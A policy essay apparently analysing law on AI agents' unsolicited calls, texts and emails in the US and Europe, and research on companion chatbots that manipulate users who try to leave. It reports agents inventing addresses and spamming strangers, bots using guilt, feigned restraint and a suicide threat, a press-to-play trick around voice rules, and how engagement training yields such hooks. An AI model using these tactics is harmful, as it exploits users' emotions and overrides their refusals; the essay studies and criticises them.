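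*Steidinger* binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it leaves autodialer claims, state laws and the FCC's own enforcement powers intact, as Eichhorn and Desilme (2026) explain in *Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls" Under Section 227(c)(5)*. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast and several other western states, had held in January 2026 in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that a text counts as a "call". Both decisions could be right, because the Ninth Circuit was interpreting the subsection on autodialers and artificial voices, not the one on do-not-call claims. Troutman Pepper Locke nevertheless describes them as a split between the courts and expects the Supreme Court to step in.

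*Howard* also shows how a small design choice can avoid the artificial-voice rule. The Republican texts contained a video with a prerecorded voice, but the plaintiff lost because the recipient had to press play to hear it. An agent could presumably text a synthetic voice message if the recipient likewise had to press play.

### Email in the United States and Europe

CAN-SPAM lets businesses email strangers until they object, and its rules apply to single commercial emails as well as bulk mail. Each email must have an accurate header and subject line, disclose that it is an advertisement, give a valid postal address and include a working way to opt out. An agent has no postal address, so its user or operator has to supply one.

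The act treats some methods of finding addresses as aggravated violations, including collecting them automatically from a website whose operator has promised not to share them and generating them by combining names, letters and numbers. The AI Village agents that invented most of the addresses they used for charities and journalists did something similar to the second method on a small scale. These provisions apply only to commercial email that already breaks another of the act's rules, so an agent that writes honest emails with a proper opt-out can scrape or guess addresses without committing an aggravated violation.

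An email from an agent offering paid research counts as commercial under CAN-SPAM. An email asking for a donation to keep the agent running probably does not, and one asking about the recipient's published work clearly does not. CAN-SPAM may therefore not have required an opt-out link in some of the most irritating emails from iLands agents.

CAN-SPAM overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where those laws target falsity or deception. A state therefore couldn't require agents to get consent before sending honest sales emails unless Congress changed the act.

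Article 13 of the European Union's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires senders to get people's consent before sending them direct marketing by electronic mail, which includes texts and other messages that the network or the person's device can store until they read them. The same article requires prior consent for marketing through automated calling systems "without human intervention". That phrase fits a voice agent well, whether or not its voice counts as artificial.

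Under an exception lawyers call the soft opt-in, a business may email its own customers about similar products if it got their addresses during a sale and lets them refuse each time. The exception would not have covered the iLands agents, which were writing to people who had never bought anything from them.

The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the EU, in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. They require consent for marketing emails to individuals and sole traders but not to companies and most other organisations, so an agent could pitch to a professor's university address without consent. EU countries also have some freedom in how they protect organisations. The British rules on voice calls cover AI agents less clearly than the EU's do. They refer to "recorded matter" transmitted by an automated system, and a company could argue that a responsive agent doesn't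 transmit anything recorded.

Like CAN-SPAM, European consent rules cover only marketing. The UK regulator counts charity fundraising and the promotion of ideals as marketing, so its rules might cover some emails that CAN-SPAM does not. Rob Pike's thank-you note would probably also have fallen outside the European rules.

### Disclosing who is calling, and that it is an AI

Recipients who know that a message comes from software can decide more quickly whether to read on. US federal law is much stricter about disclosing the responsible company than about disclosing the AI. Under existing rules, which the FCC restated in a 2024 proposal, an artificial or prerecorded voice message must begin by clearly stating who is responsible for the call, and must give that person's or business's phone number before it ends. These rules generally apply even when a call needs no consent.

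An agent that calls and says "This is Harbour Research, on 555-0100" can satisfy the duty to identify the caller without disclosing that it isn't human. The proposal that the FCC (2024) adopted on 7 August of that year would have closed this gap. According to National Law Review, callers would have had to disclose during the call that they were using AI-generated technology, and the FCC also raised the idea of a separate consent to AI calls. A person might then agree to automated reminders from a dentist without agreeing to a conversation with a machine. *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI Generated Calls* notes that the proposal also included an exemption for people who use AI to speak because of a disability.

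The main dispute was over what counts as an AI-generated call. The FCC's definition covered any call or text whose content came from machine learning, including predictive algorithms and language models. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) called the proposal overly broad and costly for campaigns. The objection about breadth was reasonable, because a text that a volunteer drafted with a chatbot and sent by hand might qualify. EPIC, which wanted strong rules, also focused on a narrower group, calls in which an AI converses with people or clones a human voice. These calls are the most likely to mislead people about what they are talking to.

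The FCC does not appear to have made the proposal a final rule, and it has more recently considered reducing callers' duties. According to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, all three commissioners voted in October 2025 to seek comment on simplifying or deleting several TCPA rules, including the requirement to give a phone number in prerecorded calls.

California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019, but its law applies only when the person using the bot intends to deceive. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication so that they will buy or sell something or vote a certain way. A clear disclosure removes liability. The law covers public-facing websites and apps, so it may not apply to a phone call or a private email.

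This law is hard to apply to agents. Someone who tells an agent to earn $20 may never have thought about whether it will pass for human. Muse's messages to a keyboard buyer in the name of its user, Matt Robb, are a harder case. If the sale had happened in California, the buyer would have been misled about who was writing, but the law defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or almost all automated, and the messages came from Robb's own Facebook account. Maine's 2025 chatbot law requires businesses, whatever their intent, to tell consumers that they are dealing with a machine whenever a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.

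Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader still, because it applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive or the message sells anything. Providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than during the first interaction. The only general exception is when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Because the duty falls on the provider, disclosure does not depend on individual users remembering to add it.

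The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That delay does not cover the disclosure duty. The amendment also gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a different part of Article 50, which requires them to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

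Article 50 applies less clearly to a general-purpose agent that someone connects to an email account. The duty probably covers the people the agent emails as well as its user, because a provider that ships an agent with email tools should expect it to write to people. But the provider might argue that the system was intended to interact only with its user.

Disclosing that a sender is an AI does little to reduce the number of emails people receive. Many of the iLands agents said they were AI, but recipients still had to open the emails to find that out.

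### One request on four channels

Suppose an agent needs $20 and finds a freelance editor in Chicago who has never heard of it. Her website lists her mobile number, email address and social media profile. The agent offers to check the references in her next article for $20, and no person reviews the message. The table shows how the law would treat this first contact, both in Chicago and if she lived in Europe.

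| Channel | Consent under US federal law | What the agent must disclose in the US | Consent in the EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call to her mobile | Required, and in writing under FCC rules | Who is responsible for the call and a phone number, but not that it is an AI | Required in the EU, probably also in the UK |
| Text message | Not required, unless the agent uses an autodialer or she is on the Do Not Call Registry | The seller's name and contact details, but not that it is an AI | Required |
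| Email | Not required | That it is an advertisement, a postal address and how to opt out, but not that it is an AI | Required |
| In-app message | No rule clearly applies | No clear federal duty | Probably required, as for email |

US law is least certain for the in-app message. CAN-SPAM covers messages to an "electronic mail address", and federal trial courts in California have applied it to messages inside MySpace and Facebook, but an appeals court could read the term more narrowly. In practice, the platform's terms of service would probably decide whether the agent could write to her. In the EU, Article 50 would require the agent's provider to make sure she learns that it is an AI, whichever channel it uses.

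If she lived in Dallas, oral consent would be enough for the voice call. If she were on the Do Not Call Registry, the text would be unlawful in either city. In Chicago, however, she could not bring a federal do-not-call claim even if the agent kept texting.

The rules depend more on what the agent asks for than on the recipient's city. If the agent asks for her opinion of its poetry, the call to her mobile still requires consent, but the email no longer needs a postal address or an opt-out link, and the Do Not Call Registry no longer blocks the text. In Europe, too, the message would probably stop counting as marketing and the consent rules would no longer apply, even though it would take her just as long to read.

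## Limits on repeat contact and the duty to stop

A person contacted by an agent can refuse further contact, but under US law the effect of that refusal depends on how they express it and who receives it. Hanging up frees the phone line but doesn't prevent another call, while a letter asking a debt collector to stop can end nearly all contact about the debt.

### Hanging up, calling hours and caps

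The TCPA sets the shortest deadline for stopping. Any system that transmits artificial or prerecorded voice messages must release the called person's line within five seconds of being notified that the person has hung up. On many landlines in 1991, a call did not end until the caller also disconnected, so a machine that kept playing its recording could prevent a household from making other calls, even for an ambulance.

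The five-second rule applies whatever the person meant by hanging up, and it has no exception for callers who have consent or something important to add. An AI voice agent will usually comply without any special design, because modern networks end the call for both sides when one hangs up. The rule covers only that call. A hang-up probably doesn't count as a request for no further calls, since the person may have been busy or lost the signal. The rule doesn't apply while the person stays on the line, even if they have said goodbye.

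The FCC's *Delivery restrictions*, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), forbid sales calls to homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the called person's local time. An agent that guesses the time zone from an area code can get this wrong. If the owner of a Chicago number has moved to Los Angeles, a call at 8 a.m. Chicago time reaches her at 6 a.m. The limit doesn't apply to non-sales calls or to a company's calls to its recent customers, and CAN-SPAM sets no hours for email.

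Some artificial-voice calls to home landlines need no consent but are limited in number. A noncommercial caller may call the same line up to three times in any 30 days, and a health-care provider may call a patient once a day, up to three times a week. These limits apply to each caller separately.

### Suppression lists and the Do Not Call Registry

A telemarketer must keep its own list of people who have told it not to call. It must record each request when the person makes it, stop calling within ten business days, and honour the request for five years. If a business hires a call centre that ignores the request, the business is still liable.

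Sales calls that use an artificial voice must also offer an automated way to opt out, by key press or spoken command, within two seconds of the caller identifying itself. When the person opts out, the system must add the number to the caller's do-not-call list and end the call immediately. An AI sales agent therefore can't respond to that opt-out by offering a discount.

A specific refusal also overrides an existing customer relationship. A business may normally make sales calls to customers on the national registry for 18 months after a purchase, or three months after an enquiry. That permission ends once a customer asks the business to stop, even if she keeps buying from it. Her request doesn't apply to the business's affiliates unless she would reasonably expect it to.

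The national Do Not Call Registry lets a person refuse sales calls from all sellers at once. It holds more than 250 million numbers, and registrations don't expire. Sellers must check their calls against a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old. A seller that calls a registered number by mistake can escape liability by showing, among other things, that it has written procedures and has trained its staff to follow them. Training makes sense when staff make the calls, but a company could train every employee and still run an AI agent that never checks the registry.

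An unsubscribe request under CAN-SPAM does not expire. The sender may offer a menu of message types if one option stops all its commercial email, and it may not sell or pass on the address of someone who has opted out. As with telemarketing, the sender has ten business days to comply. This period gave marketing departments time to circulate updated lists among contractors, but it is hard to justify for an agent that can read a refusal in seconds and send thousands of messages in two weeks.

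European law gives people one broad right that covers all channels. Under Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, a person can object at any time, without giving a reason, to the use of their personal data for direct marketing. The organisation must then stop using the data for that purpose. But an objection binds only the organisation that controls the data.

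### Debt collection

Debt collectors profit from persistence, and the people they contact can't take their business elsewhere. US law therefore limits how often collectors may call, even if the person called hasn't objected. Regulation F, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, creates a presumption of harassment when a collector places more than seven calls in seven days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of a phone conversation about that debt.

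The second limit is useful because it restricts calls more tightly after the collector has reached the person, when another call has less purpose. But the cap applies to each debt separately, so an agency collecting three debts from the same person could place 21 calls in a week without triggering the presumption, as long as nobody answers. It also counts only phone calls, so an AI agent could send texts and emails without using up the allowance, although the general ban on harassment would still apply.

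A person can end contact by telling a debt collector in writing to stop. After that, the collector may write only to confirm that it is stopping or to give notice of a specific step, such as a lawsuit. The demand doesn't cancel the debt, and it binds only the collector that receives it. If the creditor moves the debt to another agency, the person may have to write again. Under Regulation F, a spoken request only requires the collector to stop using the channel the person names, such as the phone.

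The rule limits calls by the collector, so ten AI agents working for one collector share a single allowance.

### How the FCC changed its mind about "stop"

The TCPA requires consent to artificial-voice calls but doesn't specify how a person can revoke it. In 2015, the FCC decided that people could revoke consent in any reasonable manner and that callers could not require a particular method (FCC, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, 2026). The FCC (2024) later turned this policy into detailed rules for artificial-voice calls and autodialed calls and texts.

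The 2024 rules listed seven words or phrases, including "stop", "cancel" and "unsubscribe", that always counted as a request to stop when sent in reply to a text. Other wording counted if a reasonable person would understand it as such a request. The sender could reply with one text, without marketing, to confirm the request. It could use that text to ask whether the person meant every type of message, but if they didn't answer, it had to stop them all.

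The most disputed requirement became known as "revoke all". Under it, a person who replied "stop" to a company's payment reminder would also withdraw consent to its appointment reminders and all its other robocalls and robotexts that needed consent. The FCC postponed it from April 2025 to April 2026, and then to 31 January 2027, according to Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026). The other duties, including the ten-day deadline, stayed in force.

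The FCC replaced "revoke all" before it took effect. An order released on 1 October 2026, effective 25 November, let callers treat a refusal of one category of informational message as covering only that category. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* that a refusal of a marketing message still covers all marketing from that caller. The order also dropped the ban on exclusive opt-out methods. A caller may now designate an automated opt-out during the call, a reply using one of the listed words, or a website or phone number, and ignore refusals that arrive any other way, but must disclose the method clearly in the call or text.

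The argument for opt-outs by category is that people who reply "stop" often don't want to end every kind of message, which is how the "revoke all" rule treated their replies. Someone tired of payment reminders may still want her bank to text her about a suspicious withdrawal. Utilities were similarly worried about notices they must send by law. In a survey that the American Bankers Association cited to the FCC, 62 percent of respondents were concerned that the rule would make their bank stop all messages, including fraud alerts. This shows that people value fraud alerts, but not what they mean when they reply "stop".

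Consumer advocates agreed that the rule was too broad, but the National Consumer Law Center wanted callers, as a condition, to disclose the narrower effect of a refusal and provide an automated way to refuse everything. The FCC left the automated option for later. It accepted that some people would have to refuse more than once and called the burden minimal. That is plausible for a bank with three kinds of message, but less so for a company whose software could invent a new category whenever someone refused an old one, and the FCC's rule doesn't define a category.

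Companies wanted designated methods mainly because of cost. Banks said they had to build systems to recognise unusual wording, and other businesses described employees sorting requests by hand. One commenter complained that some litigants avoided simple opt-out instructions and used obscure phrases so that they could sue. The National Consumer Law Center accepted exclusive methods if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed, since automation could make refusals take effect sooner.

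The disadvantage is that a person can refuse in plain English and still fail to revoke consent. If a clinic designates the word "stop", a patient who replies "please leave me alone" may keep getting texts. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, wanted the FCC to go further and let collectors require written refusals, as debt-collection law does. The FCC refused because it was not satisfied that such methods would protect consumers well enough.

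The FCC has asked whether to shorten the deadline to seven business days, whether companies must let people reply to texts, and whether they must offer a single way to refuse all robocalls. These questions remain open until at least 28 December 2026, when the comment period ends.

### Agents can understand a refusal

The argument that designated opt-out methods keep costs down largely assumes software that can only match keywords. Such software recognises "stop" but misses "lose my number", so a person has to read the replies. A language model can usually understand both. An agent that can negotiate a price by text should also be able to understand a request such as "don't write to me again".

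Under the FCC's new order, a clinic could use a voice agent for appointment reminders and designate a website as the only way to opt out. If a patient told the agent to stop calling, it could reply that it understood and call again the next week. The second call would probably be lawful as long as the agent had clearly disclosed the website. The order makes it easier for callers to ignore opt-out requests made in ordinary language, even though they now have cheap software that can understand those requests.

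Designated methods still have an advantage, because they make a refusal easy to prove. A key press leaves a clear record, whereas a company and a recipient may disagree about whether "not right now" meant never. A model could also misread sarcasm, or treat a complaint about one appointment as a refusal of all reminders. An agent trained to make sales may tend to read ambiguous replies as interest.

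The FCC could keep the designated methods, so that pressing a key or replying "stop" always works, and also require conversational agents to honour any words that a reasonable person would understand as a refusal. This would apply the 2024 standard to the callers that can now meet it most easily. If a reply is ambiguous, the agent could ask one short question and treat silence as a refusal.

### Five thousand first messages

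Understanding a refusal doesn't help much if the refusal stops only one of many agents. Suppose a platform hosts 5,000 agents, five for each of 1,000 people. The platform lets each agent send a stranger one unprompted email, and no more unless the stranger shows interest. Over a year of 250 business days, all 5,000 agents write to the same professor, and she refuses each email as soon as it arrives.

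| A refusal binds | Emails if refusals take effect immediately | Emails if senders use the full ten business days |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent that wrote | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All agents with the same owner | 1,000 | About 1,200 |
| All agents on the platform | 1 | About 200 |

A refusal that binds only the agent that wrote achieves nothing, because that agent wasn't allowed to write again anyway. If the professor takes half a minute to read and refuse each email, they take about 42 hours in total. That falls to a little over eight hours if each refusal binds the agent's owner, and to 30 seconds if it binds the platform and takes effect immediately.

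The delay matters most for the platform. If the emails arrive evenly, at 20 each business day, about 200 more arrive before the ten days are up. The delay affects owners less, because an owner's other four agents are unlikely to write in the same two weeks. On average, it adds one email for every five owners.

Binding the owner helps less if only some of the agents choose the same person, which is more realistic. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 agents, chosen at random, write to the professor. They will have about 49 different owners, so she gets about 49 emails instead of 50 if her refusal binds each owner. Binding the platform still cuts the total to one. When Smith complained about iLands, at least six of its agents had contacted him in two days. A refusal that bound each agent or its owner would probably have done little for him.

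Existing law would rarely treat an agent as the sender, because an agent is not a legal person. CAN-SPAM defines a sender as a person who sends a commercial message, or has it sent, and whose product or service the message promotes. If thousands of agents advertise one company's mattresses, that company is the sender and a single refusal covers all of them. But if agents sell their own small services for thousands of separate owners, each owner may count as a new sender requiring its own refusal, unless the platform's role is large enough to make it a sender too.

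The distinction also affects whether a recipient can sue. The TCPA allows a do-not-call claim only if a person receives more than one unlawful call within 12 months by or on behalf of "the same entity". Suppose someone on the registry gets 5,000 sales texts in a state where courts treat texts as calls. She could claim up to $500 for each, or $2.5 million, if one company sent them all, but she could not bring a do-not-call claim against anyone if 5,000 unconnected people each had an agent send one. For artificial-voice calls made without consent, a single call is enough for a claim.

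A platform can usually enforce a refusal better than an owner can, because it can check one list before any of its agents sends anything. The unsubscribe link that iLands added in September already covers the whole platform. Google has a similar rule for bulk email. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, counting all messages from the same main domain, must act on unsubscribe requests within two days.

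Large companies have found it difficult to coordinate refusals even among their own units. When the FCC postponed its "revoke all" requirement, it accepted that businesses needed time to make a refusal sent to one unit reach all the others. A bank, for example, may have separate systems for mortgages and credit cards, often from different suppliers. Coordination is easier for a platform that sends all its agents' email through one gateway, so the difficulty large companies have had is a weak argument against binding platforms.

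A better objection is that binding the platform can block messages that the recipient wants. A plumber who tells one homeowner's Muse to stop haggling would still want enquiries from Muse's millions of other users. For personal agents, an ordinary refusal should bind the user and all of that user's agents, and the recipient should also be able to refuse all unsolicited pitches from the platform. Binding the whole platform by default makes more sense on iLands, where strangers' agents were mostly asking for money or work.

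A proposal before the FCC could make the problem worse. The American Bankers Association, the National Consumer Law Center and ACA International suggested treating a company's affiliate or division as a separate caller if it obtains its own consent and consistently presents itself as separate. This would suit a bank whose mortgage customers think of the mortgage business as a different company, but software makes it easy to present one business under many names. For robocalls, the requirement for separate consent would limit abuse. Email needs no consent, so a similar rule there would let a business write to the same person again under each new name.

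### A do-not-contact registry for AI agents

A person has to repeat even a platform-wide refusal on every platform, and it doesn't cover agents that people run on their own servers. A registry could let a person refuse unprompted contact from all AI agents at once, as the Do Not Call Registry does for sales calls. California has a similar system for data brokers, which trade in personal information. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to every broker registered with the state.

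In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, Congress directed the FTC to draw up a plan for a national do-not-email registry and to report any concerns about it. In its 2004 report, the FTC recommended against creating one. It concluded that spammers would ignore the registry or, worse, use it as a directory of working addresses, and that the registry could not be enforced until there was a reliable way to identify an email's sender.

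Phone numbers don't carry the same risk because they have a fixed length. A machine can dial every possible number, so learning that one is on a list reveals little. There are far too many possible email addresses to try them all, which makes a list of real ones valuable. The TCPA prohibits using the Do Not Call Registry for anything except compliance, but such a ban deters only people whom the authorities can find.

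A registry could avoid publishing addresses by storing each one as a hash, a scrambled code that is impractical to reverse. A sender would hash an address the same way and check for a match. This stops people from reading addresses off the list, but they can still guess an address and check whether it is there. If the AI Village agents had checked their invented addresses against a hashed list, each match would have confirmed that the address was real.

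The registry could more safely keep the list on its own server and make senders identify themselves and pay for each check. At one cent a check, an agent writing to three plumbers would pay three cents, while someone testing a million guesses would pay $10,000. If one guess in 100 matched, each confirmed address would cost a dollar, far more than most spammers could recover. The registry could also suspend any account whose checks looked like guesswork.

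People could also abuse a registry by signing up someone else. A plumber could enter a competitor's address so that customers' agents stopped sending the competitor enquiries. The registry would need to send a confirmation link before it accepted an address, and to let people reverse their choice easily.

None of this would stop a sender who ignores the registry. More than 20 years after the Do Not Call Registry opened, the FCC still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about any other subject. An AI registry would work best against large platforms, which have known owners and can check every message automatically. It would do little to stop an agent that runs its own mail server, like the one that emailed Bruce Schneier.

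Platforms should therefore be required to honour refusals across all their agents before any registry is set up. This requirement needs no new public database and would have prevented most of the iLands emails after the first. If a registry followed, it would have to let people refuse some kinds of contact and accept others. A plumber, for example, should be able to refuse offers and requests for money but still receive an enquiry from a customer with a leaking boiler.

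## How chatbots keep people who try to leave

A companion chatbot can reply when a user says goodbye. Most of the evidence about these replies comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who audited six companion apps and ran three experiments in 2025.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since anyone can just close the app. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". Users typed at least one in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008. The figure was about 12 percent for both Flourish, a wellness companion, and an earlier experiment on loneliness.

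More than half of the longest conversations contained a goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues interpret as a sign that engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. Conversation length probably explains part of the pattern, because they searched each conversation from start to finish and a longer one gives more chances for a match. In all three collections, most conversations contained no goodbye.

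### What companion apps reply

For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers separately judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. None of the 200 replies from Flourish, the sixth app, was manipulative. (The paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells" and a rate of 37 percent, but software wrote the farewells, and the rate leaves out Flourish. With Flourish it would be 31 percent.)

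The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The counts below add up to more than 374 because some replies used more than one tactic.

- Premature exit suggests that the user is going too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" (128 replies).
- Emotional neglect implies that leaving hurts the chatbot, as in "Please don't leave, I need you!" (79).
- Emotional pressure to respond means pressing the user with questions, such as "Why? Are you going somewhere?" (74).
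- Fear of missing out is a hook that offers something for staying, such as a selfie the chatbot says it took that day (58).
- Physical or coercive restraint treats the user as unable to leave without permission. One chatbot narrated grabbing the user's arm and added, "No, you're not going" (50).
- Ignoring the goodbye means carrying on as if the user had not sent it, for example by asking another question about their weekend (12).

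Some of these are much worse than others. A friend might well say "You're leaving already?", and the simulated user gave the companions some reason to say it, because it was instructed to keep the conversation going with follow-up questions and then left abruptly. The audit did not compare the apps' replies with how people respond to such a sudden goodbye. But even if one excuses every reply that used premature exit, at least 246 of the 1,000 remain, and most of those are hard to read as innocent.

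### What the replies do to the person leaving

The main experiment tested whether such replies keep people chatting. 1,161 US adults each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. An on-screen message then told them to send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported an effect for all six.

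After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie instead mentioned having "one more thing" to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The other four tactics had smaller effects, with averages of 42 to 63 seconds and 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

News reports often repeat the paper's headline finding that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×". This refers to the rise in messages sent after the hook, not to time spent in the app. Messages rose from 0.23 after a neutral goodbye to 3.60 after a hook, an increase of 3.37, or a little over 14 times the original level. (People therefore sent nearly 16 times as many messages.) Time rose by 82 seconds, an increase of about five times its original level. The multiple for messages is so large mainly because people sent almost none after a neutral goodbye.

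To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them afterwards how curious, angry or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much it had made them want to continue for fun. They then tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra activity. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra activity. These results are weaker evidence than those on time and messages because participants rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting, and someone who had stayed might have concluded that they must have been curious.

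Politeness also kept people talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. About 43 percent of the participants answered politely, 31 percent showed curiosity and 15 percent reacted negatively. Everyone who wrote back after the hook showed curiosity, often with a question like "Sure what is it?" A third of those whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm objected, but a larger share stayed polite, and one offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

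Three quarters of the people who wrote again repeated that they were leaving, so much of the measured engagement was people saying goodbye a second time. An operator that counts messages would still record this as an increase in use.

A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, tested whether people are easier to keep from leaving after a longer conversation. Participants chatted for five or 15 minutes before receiving either the hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook worked equally well after both lengths. So a chatbot doesn't need to build a bond before this tactic works, but the experiment can't show how well it works once a bond exists. Guilt may matter much more to someone who has talked with a chatbot every night for a year than to someone who has used one for 15 minutes.

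### What the replies cost the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read one user's goodbye to a fictional companion app and the app's reply. They then rated how likely they were to stop using the app, whether they would warn others about it and whether the company deserved to be sued. The table shows their intention to stop using the app alongside the results from the audit and the main experiment.

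| Reply to the goodbye | Replies in the audit (out of 1,000) | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook (fear of missing out) | 58 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 50 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 74 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 128 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 79 | 0.93 | 70 |

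Restraint and emotional neglect made people want to quit the app and made them more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The hook kept people longest and did not significantly worsen any of these ratings. Participants only read about an app, so they were rating what they thought they would do, but the results suggest that customers will punish a company for clumsy pleading and not for the most effective tactic.

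Participants in the experiment rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply but didn't hold it against the company. This differs slightly from what De Freitas said in an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when it takes the form of a hook. Noticing the manipulation may still help users. In the abstract for a Harvard webinar in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues reported that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

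De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that companies should reconsider these tactics, or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company that chose among the tactics on purely commercial grounds would keep the hook.

### Whether real users behave the same way

Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies almost certainly caused the differences between the groups. How large the effect would be outside the experiment is much less certain. Participants were following on-screen instructions to leave, in words supplied to them, rather than acting on their own decision. They were also being paid, and some may have thought they were expected to hear Jessie out. (The researchers paid 17 cents for each extra minute but did not mention this beforehand.) A user in a hurry would probably ignore the hook, while a lonely user might stay for an hour.

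The 2025 working paper does not appear to have come out in a journal, and no independent team seems to have repeated its experiments. The second experiment reproduced the hook's effect with a nationally representative sample, but the same researchers ran it on similar software.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) provide some independent support in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these people had talked to their chatbots for weeks or months, and those who left did so for their own reasons.

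One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but she said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another wanted to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, which replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the reply frightened her enough to make her wary of trying such a relationship again. A third was visiting her human boyfriend when her companion sent notifications to her phone, one of which asked "why are you with a person and not me right now?" She hadn't said goodbye, but the unprompted messages had the same effect as a plea to stay.

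Chen and Hiniker recruited people on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached others who had posted publicly about their relationships. Their interviews show that such things happen to real users but can't show how often.

Keeping someone in a conversation for another minute is also different from creating a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is a good reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive, but it doesn't contradict the farewell experiments, which measured only the few minutes after a goodbye.

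### How training can produce a plea that nobody wrote

A chatbot can beg users to stay even if no employee wrote a plea or asked for one. Language models first learn to continue text written by people, including many stories in which somebody protests when a lover leaves. An operator then gives the model a character to play. If the character is a devoted girlfriend, "don't go" is a likely continuation when the user says goodbye.

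A user, rather than the company, may have created the character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the audit used randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-made characters. The companion that threatened suicide was one of these, based on a mentally ill character in a book.

Further training can then make such replies more common. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives each reply a score and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

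new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β),

where *r* is the reply's score and β sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its old behaviour.

Suppose a model answers 95 percent of goodbyes neutrally and 5 percent with a hook, and the developer scores each reply by how many more messages the user sends. With the averages from the main experiment and β set to 1, the neutral reply gets a weight of 0.95 × e^0.23, or about 1.20, and the hook gets 0.05 × e^3.60, or about 1.83. After training, the model would use the hook in about 60 percent of its replies to goodbyes, even if the developer chose only the scoring rule and never looked at a goodbye.

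Training on user approval can have a similar effect. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EUDAIMONIA* that models can learn to manufacture intimacy this way, because users reliably give good ratings to affection, flattery and claims to understand them as no one else does. Such training would presumably favour a wistful "leaving already?" over a role-played grab at the user's arm, since people dislike the grab.

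The audit hints at which kind of training, if either, was at work. Premature exit and emotional neglect were the most common tactics on the five apps, but they drew the fewest extra messages in the experiment. An app tuned efficiently to get messages after a goodbye should have used the hook far more often. The mix looks more like what models would produce when playing affectionate characters, perhaps with some training on approval. This is weak evidence, because regular users of PolyBuzz may respond differently from paid participants who have just started talking to Jessie.

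*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can behave manipulatively without being told to. The researchers had ten models play companions, giving each only a description of its character and the conversation so far. Another model played the user and tried to draw out a particular kind of harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8 percent of single-exchange conversations were unsafe, rising to 28.1 percent of those with seven exchanges.

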